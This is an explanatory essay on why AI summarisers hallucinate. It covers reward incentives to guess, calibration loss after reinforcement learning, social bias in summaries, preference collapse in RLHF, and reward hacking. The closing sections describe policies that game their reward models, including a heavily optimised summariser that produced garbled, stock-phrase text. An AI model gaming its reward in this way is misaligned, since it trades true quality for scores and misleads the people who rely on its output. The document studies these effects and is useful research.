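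A reward model that cannot distinguish right dates from wrong ones learns only the average preference. Under Stiennon and colleagues' loss, it scores the guess higher by ln(0.65/0.35), or 0.62. With their β of 0.05, the KL penalty would not offset this advantage until the odds of guessing had risen by a factor of e^(0.62/0.05), or about 240,000. A policy that initially abstained 99 times in 100 would then abstain about once in 2,400 times. If labellers caught nearly every wrong date, the same training would lead the policy to abstain. Confident wording could become more common in the same way if labellers prefer it to hedged wording and can't easily check whether the confidence is justified.

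These numbers are invented, and there is less evidence about what raters prefer. Of the ten benchmarks, only WildBench did not grade answers as simply right or wrong. It has a language model score responses from 1 to 10. Kalai and colleagues think its rubric may rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. But they also cite research in which RLHF and DPO reduced hallucinations such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Raters can probably recognise a conspiracy theory more easily than a wrong date of birth, so preference training might reduce obvious errors while encouraging ones that are harder to spot.

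Reinforcement learning also affects calibration. The best-known example is in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, where the pretrained model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right, but matched less well after reinforcement learning. A small calculation suggests why. Suppose the evidence supports four options with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Next-word training minimizes loss when the model reports exactly those probabilities. A model that picked options at those rates would be right 30% of the time, while one that always picked the first would be right 40% of the time. Training for correct answers therefore pushes the model towards giving the first option a probability near 100%, though it is still right only 40% of the time.

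A model can become less calibrated without hallucinating more. Kalai and Vempala interpret the GPT-4 chart as a tradeoff in which post-training reduced hallucination but worsened calibration. Under their theorem, a model that stops inventing obscure birthdays has to be miscalibrated, because it writes about such birthdays less often than its training text did. The chart also measures confidence on a multiple-choice test, not in free text. The newer SimpleQA results show overconfidence in written answers, but they don't compare any model before and after preference training, so they cannot show which training stage caused it.

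### What a model writes when it does not know

If training rewards shape how a model behaves when it doesn't know the answer, changing the rewards should change the behaviour. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested this with Llama 2 7B, a small open model, in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They call a question unfamiliar if the pretrained model does badly on it. During fine-tuning, the model can't learn to answer such questions from what it already knows, but it can lower its loss by learning the kind of answer that usually goes with them. Kang and colleagues predicted that the model would give that kind of answer, a "blind guess", whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

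In one experiment, they fine-tuned the model on multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. On new unfamiliar questions, the model's answers approached an even split between B and C, whatever the right answer was. In another, they labelled the unfamiliar examples "I don't know", and the model gave that answer more often as new questions became less familiar. When they gave the same number of "I don't know" labels to randomly chosen examples, the model abstained at about the same rate on easy and hard questions. So the labels need to be on examples the model doesn't know, and simply adding more of them does not help it distinguish what it knows from what it doesn't.

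In an experiment by Kang and colleagues, reinforcement learning led a model to guess or abstain depending on the penalty for abstaining. A correct answer gained 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. In one version, abstaining also lost 3 points. A random guess among four options then had an expected reward of 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75, which is better than −3, and the model guessed when questions were unfamiliar. In the other version, abstaining had no penalty, so answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right was above 60%. The model increasingly abstained. This is direct evidence for the incentive argument, although the model was small and the rewards came from an answer key, not from people.

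Training on longer texts usually requires a reward model to score them, and that model can also lack the relevant facts. Kang and colleagues trained models to write biographies and plot outlines, giving 2 points for each true fact and −3 for each false one. They trained two reward models, both built on Llama 2, using labels from an automatic fact-checker called FActScore. The standard one learned from texts by GPT-3.5, a stronger model. These texts contained true details that Llama 2 had not learned, so the reward model learned that unfamiliar details were often true and gave high scores to unfamiliar claims that were false. The "conservative" one learned from Llama 2's own texts, in which unfamiliar details were mostly wrong, and it did not overrate them.

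The policies trained with the two reward models produced about the same number of true facts, but the one trained with the conservative model produced far fewer false ones, partly because it wrote less. When asked about the film *The Whales of August*, the model with only supervised fine-tuning named a "fictional town" in Maine and assigned roles to the two leading actresses. The policy trained with the conservative reward model wrote only that the story was about two elderly sisters living together in Maine.

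### How far the argument applies to summaries

A summariser has the source in front of it, so lack of knowledge is a weaker explanation for its errors. The Harwick article, for example, contains both the sum and the vote. Kalai and Vempala concede this point. They see no clear statistical argument for why a model must contradict or add to a document it has been given, because anyone who can check the output against the document can filter out the mistakes. In practice the filters miss some, as the early detectors did, but the theorem about rare facts gives no reason to expect the mistakes.

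A summariser can still lack information. The source may leave out a detail that summaries of its kind usually include, as the BBC articles often did, and fine-tuning on summaries that include such missing details teaches a model to supply them. If Kang and colleagues are right, the model should keep supplying them even when it has no relevant parametric knowledge, although they did not test summaries.

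The source can also be ambiguous. Imagine that the Harwick article quoted two councillors, Reed and Shah, and then reported that "he" had voted against the repair. If both readings are equally likely, a summary that names Reed has a 50% chance of being wrong. Writing "a councillor" instead avoids that risk, but a grader who checks for the name would give it no credit.

When a source is long, the model may not have the relevant passage, as could happen with the hospital tool that used only a small fraction of the notes. Kalai and colleagues argue that search does not remove the incentive to guess, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search fails. A summariser that can't find a drug's dose is in much the same position as a model asked for a birthday it has never seen.

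A summariser usually abstains by leaving out a doubtful detail, and whether this improves its score depends on the grader. If a summary makes ten claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, it has only about a 60% chance of being free of error. A grader who fails any summary with a mistake therefore rewards writing less, while one who counts the important points covered and deducts nothing for errors rewards guessing. Stiennon and colleagues told their labellers to put the essence of a post above accuracy, which could have favoured fuller summaries, but each labeller could also read the source and reject a false claim.

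Errors about something plainly stated in the source need another explanation. Kalai and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The answer is 1, and the word was in the question. They attribute the error to a poor model, one that processes text as tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word and counted correctly. Their theorem covers such errors in that a model unable to tell valid answers from invalid ones will also write invalid ones. For a summary, though, this does not explain why the model failed to tell 2 million from 3 million. Guessing would explain the Harwick error only if the model had lost track of the figure.

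### Objections to teaching models to abstain

In *PretrainRL*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) argue that the incentive argument addresses only a symptom. Teaching a model to say "I don't know" hides its errors without correcting them, they object, and can make it abstain on questions it could answer. They think the errors arise because common facts crowd out rare ones in training. If the training data states a thousand times more often that brand A's shoes are red than that brand B's are blue, a model may learn to associate shoes with red and ignore the brand.

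Their results suggest that some wrong answers are not due to missing knowledge. On PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure subjects, the small model Qwen3-4B answered 13% correctly, but the right answer was among its few most probable answers for 32% of the questions. Further training on the correct facts raised its accuracy to 30%. When the researchers also made its most likely wrong answers less probable, accuracy reached 38%. Learning only to abstain would not have raised accuracy.

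Kalai and colleagues could reply that some questions have no available answer, so even a model that learned better would still need to abstain. They acknowledge that good behaviour under the stated penalties they propose may not carry over to ordinary requests, because real users rarely say how confident a model should be before it answers. Sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" also leaves out hedged statements and differences in how much an error matters.

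For summaries, the objection about common facts may be the more serious. A penalty for errors discourages a model from writing a claim only if the model gives it a low probability of being right. If training on many reports of unanimous votes has made the model confident that this vote was unanimous too, it will write "unanimously" under any of the penalties in the table.

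## The view that the errors follow social and statistical bias

If a model has read many reports of unanimous votes and few of split ones, it will probably misreport split votes as unanimous more often than the reverse. Researchers who study bias argue that this skew matters as much as the number of errors, because it determines who the errors harm and gives a clue to their cause.

Suppose two models each summarise the same 10,000 biographies and each gets the nationality wrong in 500. The first model's errors are spread across people of every background, while the second's all fall on the 1,000 people with Vietnamese names, half of whom are given the wrong nationality. Both models have a hallucination rate of 5%, so an editor who looked only at that figure would think them equally good. The first model's errors may be misreadings of the text, but the second model has evidently learned to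 infer nationality from names.

Bias can also affect summaries that contain no false statements, as when a hundred accurate summaries of council meetings all leave out the losing side.

But researchers can detect a bias only by comparing many summaries with a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change the result.

### Measuring amplification

Zhao and colleagues worked with programs that label photographs. For each activity, they took the share of training pictures in which the person was a woman or a man, and then the same share in the program's labels for new pictures:

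b(activity, group) = pictures of the activity with that group / pictures of the activity with any group

Amplification is the program's b minus the training b, averaged over the activities. The calculation includes a group only for activities where it already has more than an equal share in the training data. For women and cooking, the difference is 0.84 − 0.66, or 0.18.

The same arithmetic would work for council reports. Suppose that men make 60% of the remarks in favour of spending in the training reports and 70% of the remarks against it, and that the figures in the model's summaries are 70% and 68%. The changes are +0.10 and −0.02, so the mean amplification is 0.04. Zhao and colleagues found a mean of 0.050 across 212 activities, and 0.072 for activities where one sex appeared in at least 70% of the training pictures. Men did the "tuning" in 88% of the training pictures and in 100% of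 the program's labels.

A model can exaggerate a skew in its data without being prejudiced in the ordinary sense. If most of the people pictured cooking are women, a program that can't tell who is cooking in a dark picture will be right most often by always answering "woman". Similarly, a model unsure of a multiple-choice question does best by always picking the most likely option. Training for accuracy therefore favours exaggerating the skew wherever the evidence is weak.

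A model that only reproduces a skew does not amplify it. The survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) explains that a model that predicts a label at different rates for men and women counts as amplifying only if those rates differ from the ones in its training data. If men make 70% of the remarks in the reports a summariser learned from and 70% of the remarks in its summaries, the summariser has zero amplification, though some readers would still object to it.

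Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, used the original study's published predictions to show that Zhao's measure has its own flaws. In one collection of pictures, 56% of the people shown with ovens were men, so the measure treats ovens as linked to men. But men were about 71% of all the people in the collection, so they appeared with ovens less often than their share would suggest. The program strengthened the real link, between ovens and women, and the measure recorded this as a fall in bias of 0.10.

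The measure also doesn't show which way a bias runs. The share of men among people with keyboards rose from 70% in the training pictures to 83% in the program's labels. This could mean that the program detected a man and wrongly inferred a keyboard, or that it detected a keyboard and wrongly labelled the person a man. Wang and Russakovsky therefore calculate two numbers. One compares how often the program reports an object, given the person's true sex, with how often the object is there. The other compares how often it reports a man, given the true object, with how often the person is a man. The program underreported keyboards in pictures of men but labelled 78% of the people with keyboards as men, when the true figure was 70%, so the fault was in how it assigned sex. Similarly, a summarizer that writes "South Korea" after reading a Korean name needs a different fix from one that writes "he"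 after reading "chairman".

These measurements are fragile. When Wang and Russakovsky changed the program's cut-off so that it labelled the right overall proportion of people as men, amplification on the older measure fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Zhao's correction, which was designed to reduce amplification, had only lowered it to 0.021. Training the same model again from a different random start can also change the result considerably, yet 25 of the 48 fairness papers that Wang and Russakovsky checked gave no error bars. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) compares later measures for image captions, which are closer to summaries because they are free text, and finds that only one meets all its criteria.

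Free text also has no single right answer to serve as a baseline. Wang and Russakovsky had a language model fill in pronouns for people in various occupations. For the same output, the model's bias amplification was 0.137 when the baseline was an equal split between "he" and "she", 0.037 when it was the wording of Wikipedia, and −0.125 when it was American employment statistics.

### Wrong nationalities

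In *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?* (2023), Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues give the clearest evidence that a social bias can produce false statements in summaries. They gave a BART model fine-tuned on XSum a short text about Jung Lee, a French writer born in Paris. The model wrote, "Jung Lee is one of South Korea's best-known writers."

To find out how often this happens, they collected the opening paragraphs of more than 9,000 Wikipedia biographies, covering fifteen nationalities. Each paragraph states where the person is from. They then replaced the name with one from another country and left the rest unchanged. In one paragraph, the French sprinter Antoine Richard became Naoki Tsukahara, still described as "from France" and a five-time French champion at 100 metres. BART wrote that Tsukahara "was born in Tokyo, Japan to a Japanese father and French mother", although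 the text mentions neither Tokyo nor any parents.

Ladhak and colleagues sampled 400 altered biographies for each pair of countries. They counted an error when the summary gave the nationality associated with the new name instead of the one in the text. The table also includes PEGASUS, a summariser that copies about eight tokens in a row from its source, compared with about two for BART.

| Origin of the new name | Pretrained BART guesses the country from the name | Wrong nationality: BART | BART with adapter | BART, last layer only | PEGASUS |
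|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | 14.3% | 2.8% | 2.1% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Africa | 35.3% | 3.7% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Europe | 54.5% | 13.1% | 8.1% | 3.0% | 1.4% |
| Asia | 71.2% | 27.1% | 12.8% | 11.6% | 4.6% |

To get the guesses, they gave BART a sentence of the form "[Name] is a citizen of ..." before training it to summarise, and checked whether the country it ranked most likely was correct. BART was correct for 92% of the Vietnamese names. Across the fifteen nationalities, the rank correlation between these guesses and the errors in summaries was about 0.8 for both BART and PEGASUS. When they fine-tuned BART on other news collections, the errors became less common but the correlation rose above 0.9.

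BART had apparently learned something about kinds of names, beyond any facts it remembered about the people who had them. If memorised Wikipedia pages about those people explained the errors, the European and American names should have caused as many errors as the Asian ones, because all the names came from Wikipedia. Ladhak and colleagues also repeated the test with names from outside Wikipedia. The error rate was 4% for German names and 2% for French names, against 26% for Chinese and 32% for Vietnamese.

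How developers fine-tune a model affects how often the errors occur. They can train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and leave the pretrained weights unchanged. With an adapter, BART's overall error rate fell from 12.9% to 6.7%, and its summaries matched the journalists' almost as well as before. Training only the last layer cut the rate to 4.6%, but the model then copied more of the text. Ladhak and colleagues conclude that these changes reduce the number of errors but leave their distribution essentially unchanged. Asian names had the highest error rate in every version, but the gap varied. Their rate was about ten times that of names from the Americas with ordinary fine-tuning, six times with the adapter and sixteen times with last-layer training.

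Pretraining thus seems to determine which names lead to errors, while fine-tuning determines how often the model makes them. That would make sense if models learn from XSum's introductions to add details, since a person's name is an easy source of them.

BART amplified a bias relative to its source texts, but whether it did so relative to its training data is unknown. Every biography stated the nationality plainly, whatever the name, so the sources give no reason for Asian names to cause more errors than American ones, and the gap of 24 percentage points came from the summariser. Ladhak and colleagues did not count how often people with such names had each nationality in BART's pretraining text. If 95% of the Jung Lees in that text were Korean, a model that calls them Korean in a third of its summaries has a weaker association than its training data had. The experiment is therefore good evidence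 that models carry associations from pretraining into summaries, even when the source contradicts them, but it does not show that models strengthen those associations.

The origin of the association is also uncertain. Ladhak and colleagues suggest that the training text may stereotype Asian people. They also point out that Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese each belong mainly to one country, whereas Swahili is a national language of both Kenya and Tanzania. If that is the reason, a Vietnamese name is better evidence of nationality than a Swahili one, and BART's guesses were statistically reasonable. But BART didn't need to guess when the text gave the nationality as "French". Such guesses harm people whose names and nationalities don't match, many of them migrants or the children of migrants.

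### Whom summaries mention and whom they invent

*Bias in News Summarization* (Steen and Markert, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of bias in how summarisers treat different groups of people. A summariser has inclusion bias if a person's group affects the chance that the summary mentions them. It has hallucination bias if it invents people from one group more often than from another. Representation bias is broader and covers any systematic difference, harmful or not, between summaries of similar texts about different groups.

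These definitions do not require a summariser to correct its source, because Steen and Markert want the summary to be faithful to the article, including any slant, and to add no slant of its own. Some researchers want summaries to represent all groups equally, but a summary of an article about a men's football match would then have to add women who are not in the article.

In practice the two are hard to separate. In the XSum articles, 74% of the gendered words, such as "father" and "mother", are male. Articles with more male words are also more often about sport, and those with more female words are more often about families. Steen and Markert wrote some simple summarisers to show how this can mislead. One picked three sentences at random, and another was designed to be sexist, looking for male words in sports articles and female words in family ones. On CNN/Daily Mail, the random program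 had a bias score of 0.15 against an equal split and the sexist one had 0.02, where zero means no bias. Measured against the articles' own proportions, the scores were 0.02 and 0.10, which correctly ranks the sexist program as more biased. But a third program, which only took more sentences from sports articles than from family ones, scored 0.14, so it looked more biased than the sexist one.

To remove the slant from the sources, they made 20 versions of each of 683 news agency articles, changing first names, titles and pronouns so that a person's sex was no longer related to the topic. They then tested seven summarisers: two versions each of BART and PEGASUS, and three sizes of Llama 2 chat.

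They found very little inclusion bias. The odds of being mentioned differed by at most 4% between men and women. The test could detect a larger bias, since the difference rose to 71% when they told one of the Llama models to focus on women. Differences between people with stereotypically Black and white names were similarly small, except that the XSum version of BART favoured people with Black-associated names by 17%.

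However, between 81% and 94% of the invented people whose sex the researchers' program could identify were men, depending on the summariser. Many were politicians from the period of the articles, such as Mikhail Gorbachev and Richard Nixon. Sometimes the model restored the name from the original article, or added a famous person's first name where the text had only a surname. BART and PEGASUS also credited texts to well-known contributors to the BBC or CNN, apparently from memorised wording. These statements are unsupported, and many are false.

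The articles had equal numbers of men and women, so this skew too came from the models. It might exceed the skew in the training data. Men made up 87% of the people invented by the version of BART trained on XSum, while 74% of the gendered words in XSum articles are male. But the second figure counts words rather than people, and many of the invented names probably came from the pretraining data, where nobody has measured the proportion of men.

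The same model, BART, sometimes added that a woman was the first to hold her position. When an article reported the appointment of a woman named Melissa Levin, BART called her the company's first female executive, which the article did not say. Its summaries contained "first woman" 12 times and "first female" 11 times, against one "first man" and no "first male". The error was rare among BART's thousands of summaries, and the other six summarisers showed no such pattern. It presents a woman in charge as unusual without evidence, even if it may look like a compliment.

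The good result for inclusion may not carry over to other tasks. In a news story the main people usually appear in the opening sentences, so a summariser can choose well by drawing on those sentences. Steen and Markert warn that bias could be greater when a model must choose among several documents, and they cite earlier studies of tweets and opinions in which summaries underrepresented minority groups.

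### Accurate sentences and slanted summaries

More recent work examines how a summary can mislead through emphasis and wording without making a false statement. Framing an event means selecting and stressing parts of it so that readers favour one interpretation. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) give the example of a study that found donkey, water buffalo and goat in South African burgers and sausages. The BBC's introduction reported only this finding, while a model's summary said that the country had "been hit by a growing scandal". Pastorino and Moosavi consider both versions compatible with the facts, though "growing" would need some support in the article.

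Pastorino and Moosavi had three GPT models vote on whether each of 15,499 summaries of XSum articles, produced by 27 systems, was framed. A linguistics expert judged 320 of the summaries and found framing in 78% of those the models had labelled as framed and in 16% of the rest. Pastorino and Moosavi used these percentages to correct the overall rates. After correction, journalists framed about 31% of their introductions on health and science and 53% of those on politics. Large models such as GPT-4 and Claude often had higher rates than the journalists, and nearly all the large models did on politics. Models fine-tuned on XSum framed less than the versions without fine-tuning.

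This shows a difference in style between large models and BBC journalists, but it is not yet evidence of bias amplification. The comparison is with the journalists' introductions, not the articles, so a model could raise its rate by faithfully carrying over an article's slant. The labels also record whether a summary is slanted but not in which direction, so a model that slanted half its political summaries to the left and half to the right would have a rate near the top of the scale but no overall lean. Length may also play a small part, since the framed texts averaged 147 words and the others 83.

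Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Story Gets Told?*, compare summaries with their sources directly. They used 154 interviews in which Black and white Americans described their lives as if they were the chapters of a book. The interviews are not public, so the models could not have seen them in training. For each one, the researchers measured features such as the share of emotional words in the interview and in the summaries, and calculated

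shift = 2 × (summary − interview) / (summary + interview)

If 4% of a man's words are emotional and only 2% of the words in his summary are, the shift is −0.67. For a woman whose share falls from 4% to 3%, it is −0.29. Any summary may lose some emotion, so a sign of bias is a loss that is regularly larger for one group. In a second test, the researchers added the speaker's race and sex to the prompt and checked whether the model then listed different themes for the same life.

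Subbiah and colleagues report bias by both race and gender, including stereotypes against men who express emotion. Three psychology researchers also read eight of the interviews in full and judged the summaries. Some of the distortions were serious. A Black interviewee had described growing up in Black communities with few good experiences of white people, and a model falsely summarised this as "hatred for white people". In another interview, a man recalled doing well at school before family troubles contributed to his addiction. The summary left out the early success and falsely said that his whole life had revolved around addiction.

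### How preference training could enlarge a majority

BART and PEGASUS had no preference training, so a model does not need RLHF to make errors that follow social bias. RLHF could still increase an existing bias. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that this can happen even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly.

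Imagine a longer version of the Harwick article that gives the arguments on both sides. One accurate summary ends with the supporters' case and another with the opponents'. Of the labellers, 60% prefer the first. A perfect reward model then scores it higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. The policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty satisfies

odds after RLHF = odds before RLHF × (0.6/0.4)^(1/β)

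where the odds are the probability of the supporters' version divided by that of the opponents' version. If β is 1 and the SFT model wrote the two equally often, the result is 60/40, which matches the labellers. But if the SFT model already had a 60/40 split, the odds become 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25, and the split becomes 69/31. In effect, the training has counted the same majority twice.

| Supporters' version before RLHF | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.5 | After, β = 0.05 |
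|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 60% | 99.95% |
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 99.97% |
| 60% | 69% | 77% | 99.98% |

Xiao and colleagues use "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which the minority's choice almost disappears. They attribute this to the KL penalty's reference model. If that model almost never writes the opponents' version, the trained policy will almost never write it either, however many labellers like it. A small β has a similar result because the reward then outweighs the penalty. With no penalty, a 51% majority would be enough to eliminate the other version. At the β of 0.05 that Stiennon and colleagues used, the odds in the Harwick example rise by a factor of about 3,300.

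These are the end points of ideal training, and developers usually stop earlier. Xiao and colleagues say that stopping early reduces the bias but can't remove it, because training still moves the model towards the wrong target. At high β, the bias can also go the other way. In the first row of the table, the labellers were split 60/40, but a model that had favoured the minority's version ends with an even split.

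It is also debatable whether a model should preserve a 60/40 split among labellers. Always siding with the majority hides a real division of opinion if the labellers disagree over which councillors to quote, but it is the right behaviour if they disagree because 40% of them overlooked a wrong figure. Preference collapse therefore mainly explains slanted selection. It would produce false statements only where most labellers preferred a false version, and the underlying cause would then be their mistake.

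The experimental support is indirect. Xiao and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and the smaller OPT-1.3B on dialogues rather than summaries. When they compared two random responses to the same prompt, the model before RLHF often gave nearly all the probability to one, while the reward model was more evenly divided. They suspect length is partly responsible, since a long answer generally has a far lower probability than a short one, whatever opinion it expresses. A different penalty brought the trained models' preferences closer to the reward model's, by 29% for Llama and 41% for OPT. They also cite earlier work in which language models often gave more than 99% of the probability to the dominant opinion in a population. Their theory would explain this, but so might other factors, such as the choice of labellers.

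*Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues, 2026) reports that RLHF removes emotion from summaries, replacing phrases like "deeply concerning" with neutral statements of fact. The researchers trained two open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, on Reddit posts and news articles. They used a classifier to score the sentiment of the summaries and calculated the variance of the scores, which falls as summaries become more alike in tone. The variance was 0.210 after supervised fine-tuning. After RLHF, it was 0.184 with β at 0.05, 0.121 at 0.1 and 0.073 at 0.2. DPO also lowered it, to between 0.141 and 0.168.

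A larger β should keep the variance closer to the SFT model's 0.210, but in the RLHF figures the variance moved further away. Krasitskii and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to the penalty, which they say accounts for about 82% of the pressure against emotional words. But their published figures are 18% positive and 82% negative for the penalty, and 42% positive and 58% negative for the reward model. Each pair adds up to 100%, so the 82% seems to be the negative share of the penalty's own influence, rather than the penalty's share of the total pressure.

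The flattening may be real. Three annotators who compared 50 pairs of summaries also found the RLHF versions more neutral (a mean score of 2.1 against 3.4). Krasitskii and colleagues state that factual correctness improves, but they did not measure factual errors. A calm summary of a frightened Reddit post may contain no false sentence, and it is biased between groups only if some people's feelings disappear more than others'. Krasitskii and colleagues claim such a difference, with Finnish and Hungarian losing more than other languages. After training, however, the variance was 0.163 for Finnish and 0.175 for Hungarian, both higher than the 0.121 for English. Figures from before training would be needed to tell which language lost most.

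## The view that the model is gaming its reward

Preference training can change the tone of a summary or favour one side of an argument. It can also reward false statements if labellers cannot check every claim.

Suppose a labeller has five minutes to compare two summaries of a forty-page planning report. She can tell at once which one reads better, but she would have to find the figure on page 31 to know whether the council approved 2 million pounds or 3 million. If she doesn't check, she will rate a convincing wrong figure as highly as the right one. The reward model learns from choices like hers, so its scores won't favour the right figure either.

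A false summary can even get a higher reward than a true one. Many readers would find "unanimously approved" tidier than an account of a five-to-four vote. If 60% of labellers prefer the tidy version when they don't check the vote, and everyone who checks rejects it, the tidy version wins most comparisons as long as fewer than one labeller in six checks. If one in ten checks, it wins 54% of the time. By the same arithmetic as for guessed dates, full optimisation with β at 0.05 then multiplies the odds of writing the tidy version by about 25. A model that called split votes unanimous in 5% of its summaries before RLHF would call them unanimous in 57% afterwards.

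Researchers call this reward hacking, or gaming the reward. This explanation doesn't assume that the model plans to exploit the reward, though both terms suggest it. PPO raises the probability of whatever scored well, even if nothing inside the model represents the statement as false.

### What the definition requires

Skalse and colleagues define hackability as a relation between a proxy reward and the true reward. The two are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, judging each policy by the average reward it earns. Suppose one policy always writes the accurate Harwick summary and another always writes the unanimous one. If the proxy gives them 1.0 and 1.6, while careful readers would give them 6 and 3 out of 7, the two rewards are hackable, because switching from the accurate policy to the other raises the proxy reward and lowers the quality.

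A proxy can leave something out and still be safe. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot cleaning a house in which three rooms matter equally. If its reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, a choice of rooms that scores higher than another is never worse for the owner. If the reward counts only the attic, the robot scores higher by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms, which leaves the owner worse off. Roughly, a reward can safely overlook details if together they matter less than any one detail it counts. A reward model that responds to clarity and ignores wrong sums of money would fail that test for most readers of council news.

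The definition becomes very strict once policies can mix their outputs. For example, an accurate summary, a vague one and a wrong one might have true values of 3, 2 and 0 and proxy scores of 3, 1 and 0. Both scales rank the summaries in the same order. But a policy that writes the accurate summary half the time and the wrong one half the time averages 1.5 on both scales, while a policy that always writes the vague summary has a lower proxy score of 1 and a higher true value of 2. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every such mixture is allowed, two reward functions are always hackable unless one of them is constant or they rank all policies in the same order.

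By this standard, practically every reward model is hackable, so the definition shows that training could produce errors of this kind, but not that it did in any particular model. Laidlaw and colleagues offer a more selective definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). They start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving in a traffic simulation, and require the proxy to correlate with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

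For a summariser, the natural base policy is the SFT model. Whether the model is reward hacking then depends on how much accuracy counts towards true quality. Suppose RLHF makes summaries much more complete but adds a few wrong figures. If readers judge the new summaries better overall, Laidlaw and colleagues would not call this reward hacking, even if the wrong figures came directly from a fault in the reward model.

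### What human feedback did to Reddit summaries

Stiennon and colleagues recorded both what their labellers preferred and what their reward models had learned, which makes their project a good place to look for reward hacking. They started with about 3 million Reddit posts and kept those on topics that general readers could follow. They also kept only posts whose writers had summarized them in 24 to 48 tokens, to reduce the influence of length on the comparisons.

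The labelling was careful. Before seeing a post, labellers wrote down what they understood from each summary alone, which revealed ambiguities. They then compared the summaries on a nine-point scale. In one set of comparisons, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The researchers dismissed labellers who disagreed with them too often.

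The training succeeded by the labellers' judgement. They preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to those written by the Reddit posters 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large with only supervised fine-tuning, the figure was 43%. The feedback models also beat the supervised ones in separate ratings of coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, most clearly on coverage. The 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model earned a perfect overall score for 45% of its summaries, against 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the Reddit posters.

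The feedback models wrote longer summaries, which cover more, and length explained about a third of the larger model's advantage over its supervised counterpart. With length held constant, labellers still preferred its summaries to the human-written reference summaries about 65% of the time. Within a 48-token limit, a longer summary is often better, so the extra length alone isn't reward hacking. However, the reward model did overvalue length. When people improved a summary by making it shorter, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while human judges chose it 76.4% of the time.

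Stiennon and colleagues tested whether their reward models penalised factual errors. When they swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the gaming argument, in which a reward model rewards only fluency. When labellers made small edits to improve summaries, the model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% of the time that a separate group of people preferred it.

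One Reddit summary said that a friend had smashed the writer's phone "and now I lost a good friend". A labeller corrected the last word to "phone", and the reward fell by 0.64. The edit made the summary correct but gave the story a less likely ending. Of seven edits sampled at random from those that changed the reward considerably, this was the only one that lowered it. In another test, the researchers added "What should I do?" to summaries of stories from a forum where people describe embarrassing events. The writers had not asked for advice, although writers on many other forums do. The smaller reward model scored the version with the invented question higher about two-thirds of the time, and the larger one did so about a quarter of the time.

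Labellers sometimes preferred an inaccurate summary to an accurate one. In a post about shopping for a wedding dress, the writer feared that she would cry because her mother had left when she was a child. One summary said, wrongly, that she had doubts about trying on dresses. The other accurately reported a single worry but missed the main point. Four labellers chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one. Stiennon and colleagues picked this example to illustrate the conflict between accuracy and coverage, so it doesn't show how often labellers make such choices. In other cases, labellers marked summaries down for invented details. Stiennon and colleagues examined 20 news summaries whose human-written references had scored far below the opening sentences of the articles, and 10 of the references contained information that the article lacked. Labellers may have penalized such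 additions because the posts and articles were short enough to check.

Stiennon and colleagues tested the effect of stronger optimisation by training a series of policies against an earlier reward model, with progressively weaker KL penalties. Labellers compared the results with the reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the labellers' preference for them fell while the reward model predicted further gains, and eventually people preferred the summaries with lower rewards.

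The most heavily optimised policy had a KL divergence of about 250 from the SFT model, more than ten times that of either of the project's final models. It summarised a request for help with a broken fridge as a complaint that the landlord "stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair", ending in "pls halp". Six of its eight published summaries mention some attempt at a compromise, which none of the reference summaries does, so the policy had probably learned a stock phrase that scored well whatever the post contained. This is a clear case of reward hacking, and the summaries include what look like invented details. But they are obviously bad, so the experiment doesn't show that the same process produces fluent errors.

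### How quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall more precisely. Having people judge every policy would have been too expensive, so they replaced the human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on those labels, and optimised policies against the smaller models. Because the gold model defined quality, they could measure quality at every point in training.

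For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d × (α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and its starting point, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. (This β has nothing to do with the strength of the KL penalty.) The starting policy has a score of 0, and one unit is a standard deviation of the gold model's scores. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at log d = α/β − 1.

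With invented values of α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the curve looks like this:

| d | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 0.57 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 0.74 (peak) |
| 12 | 144 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 400 | 0.01 |
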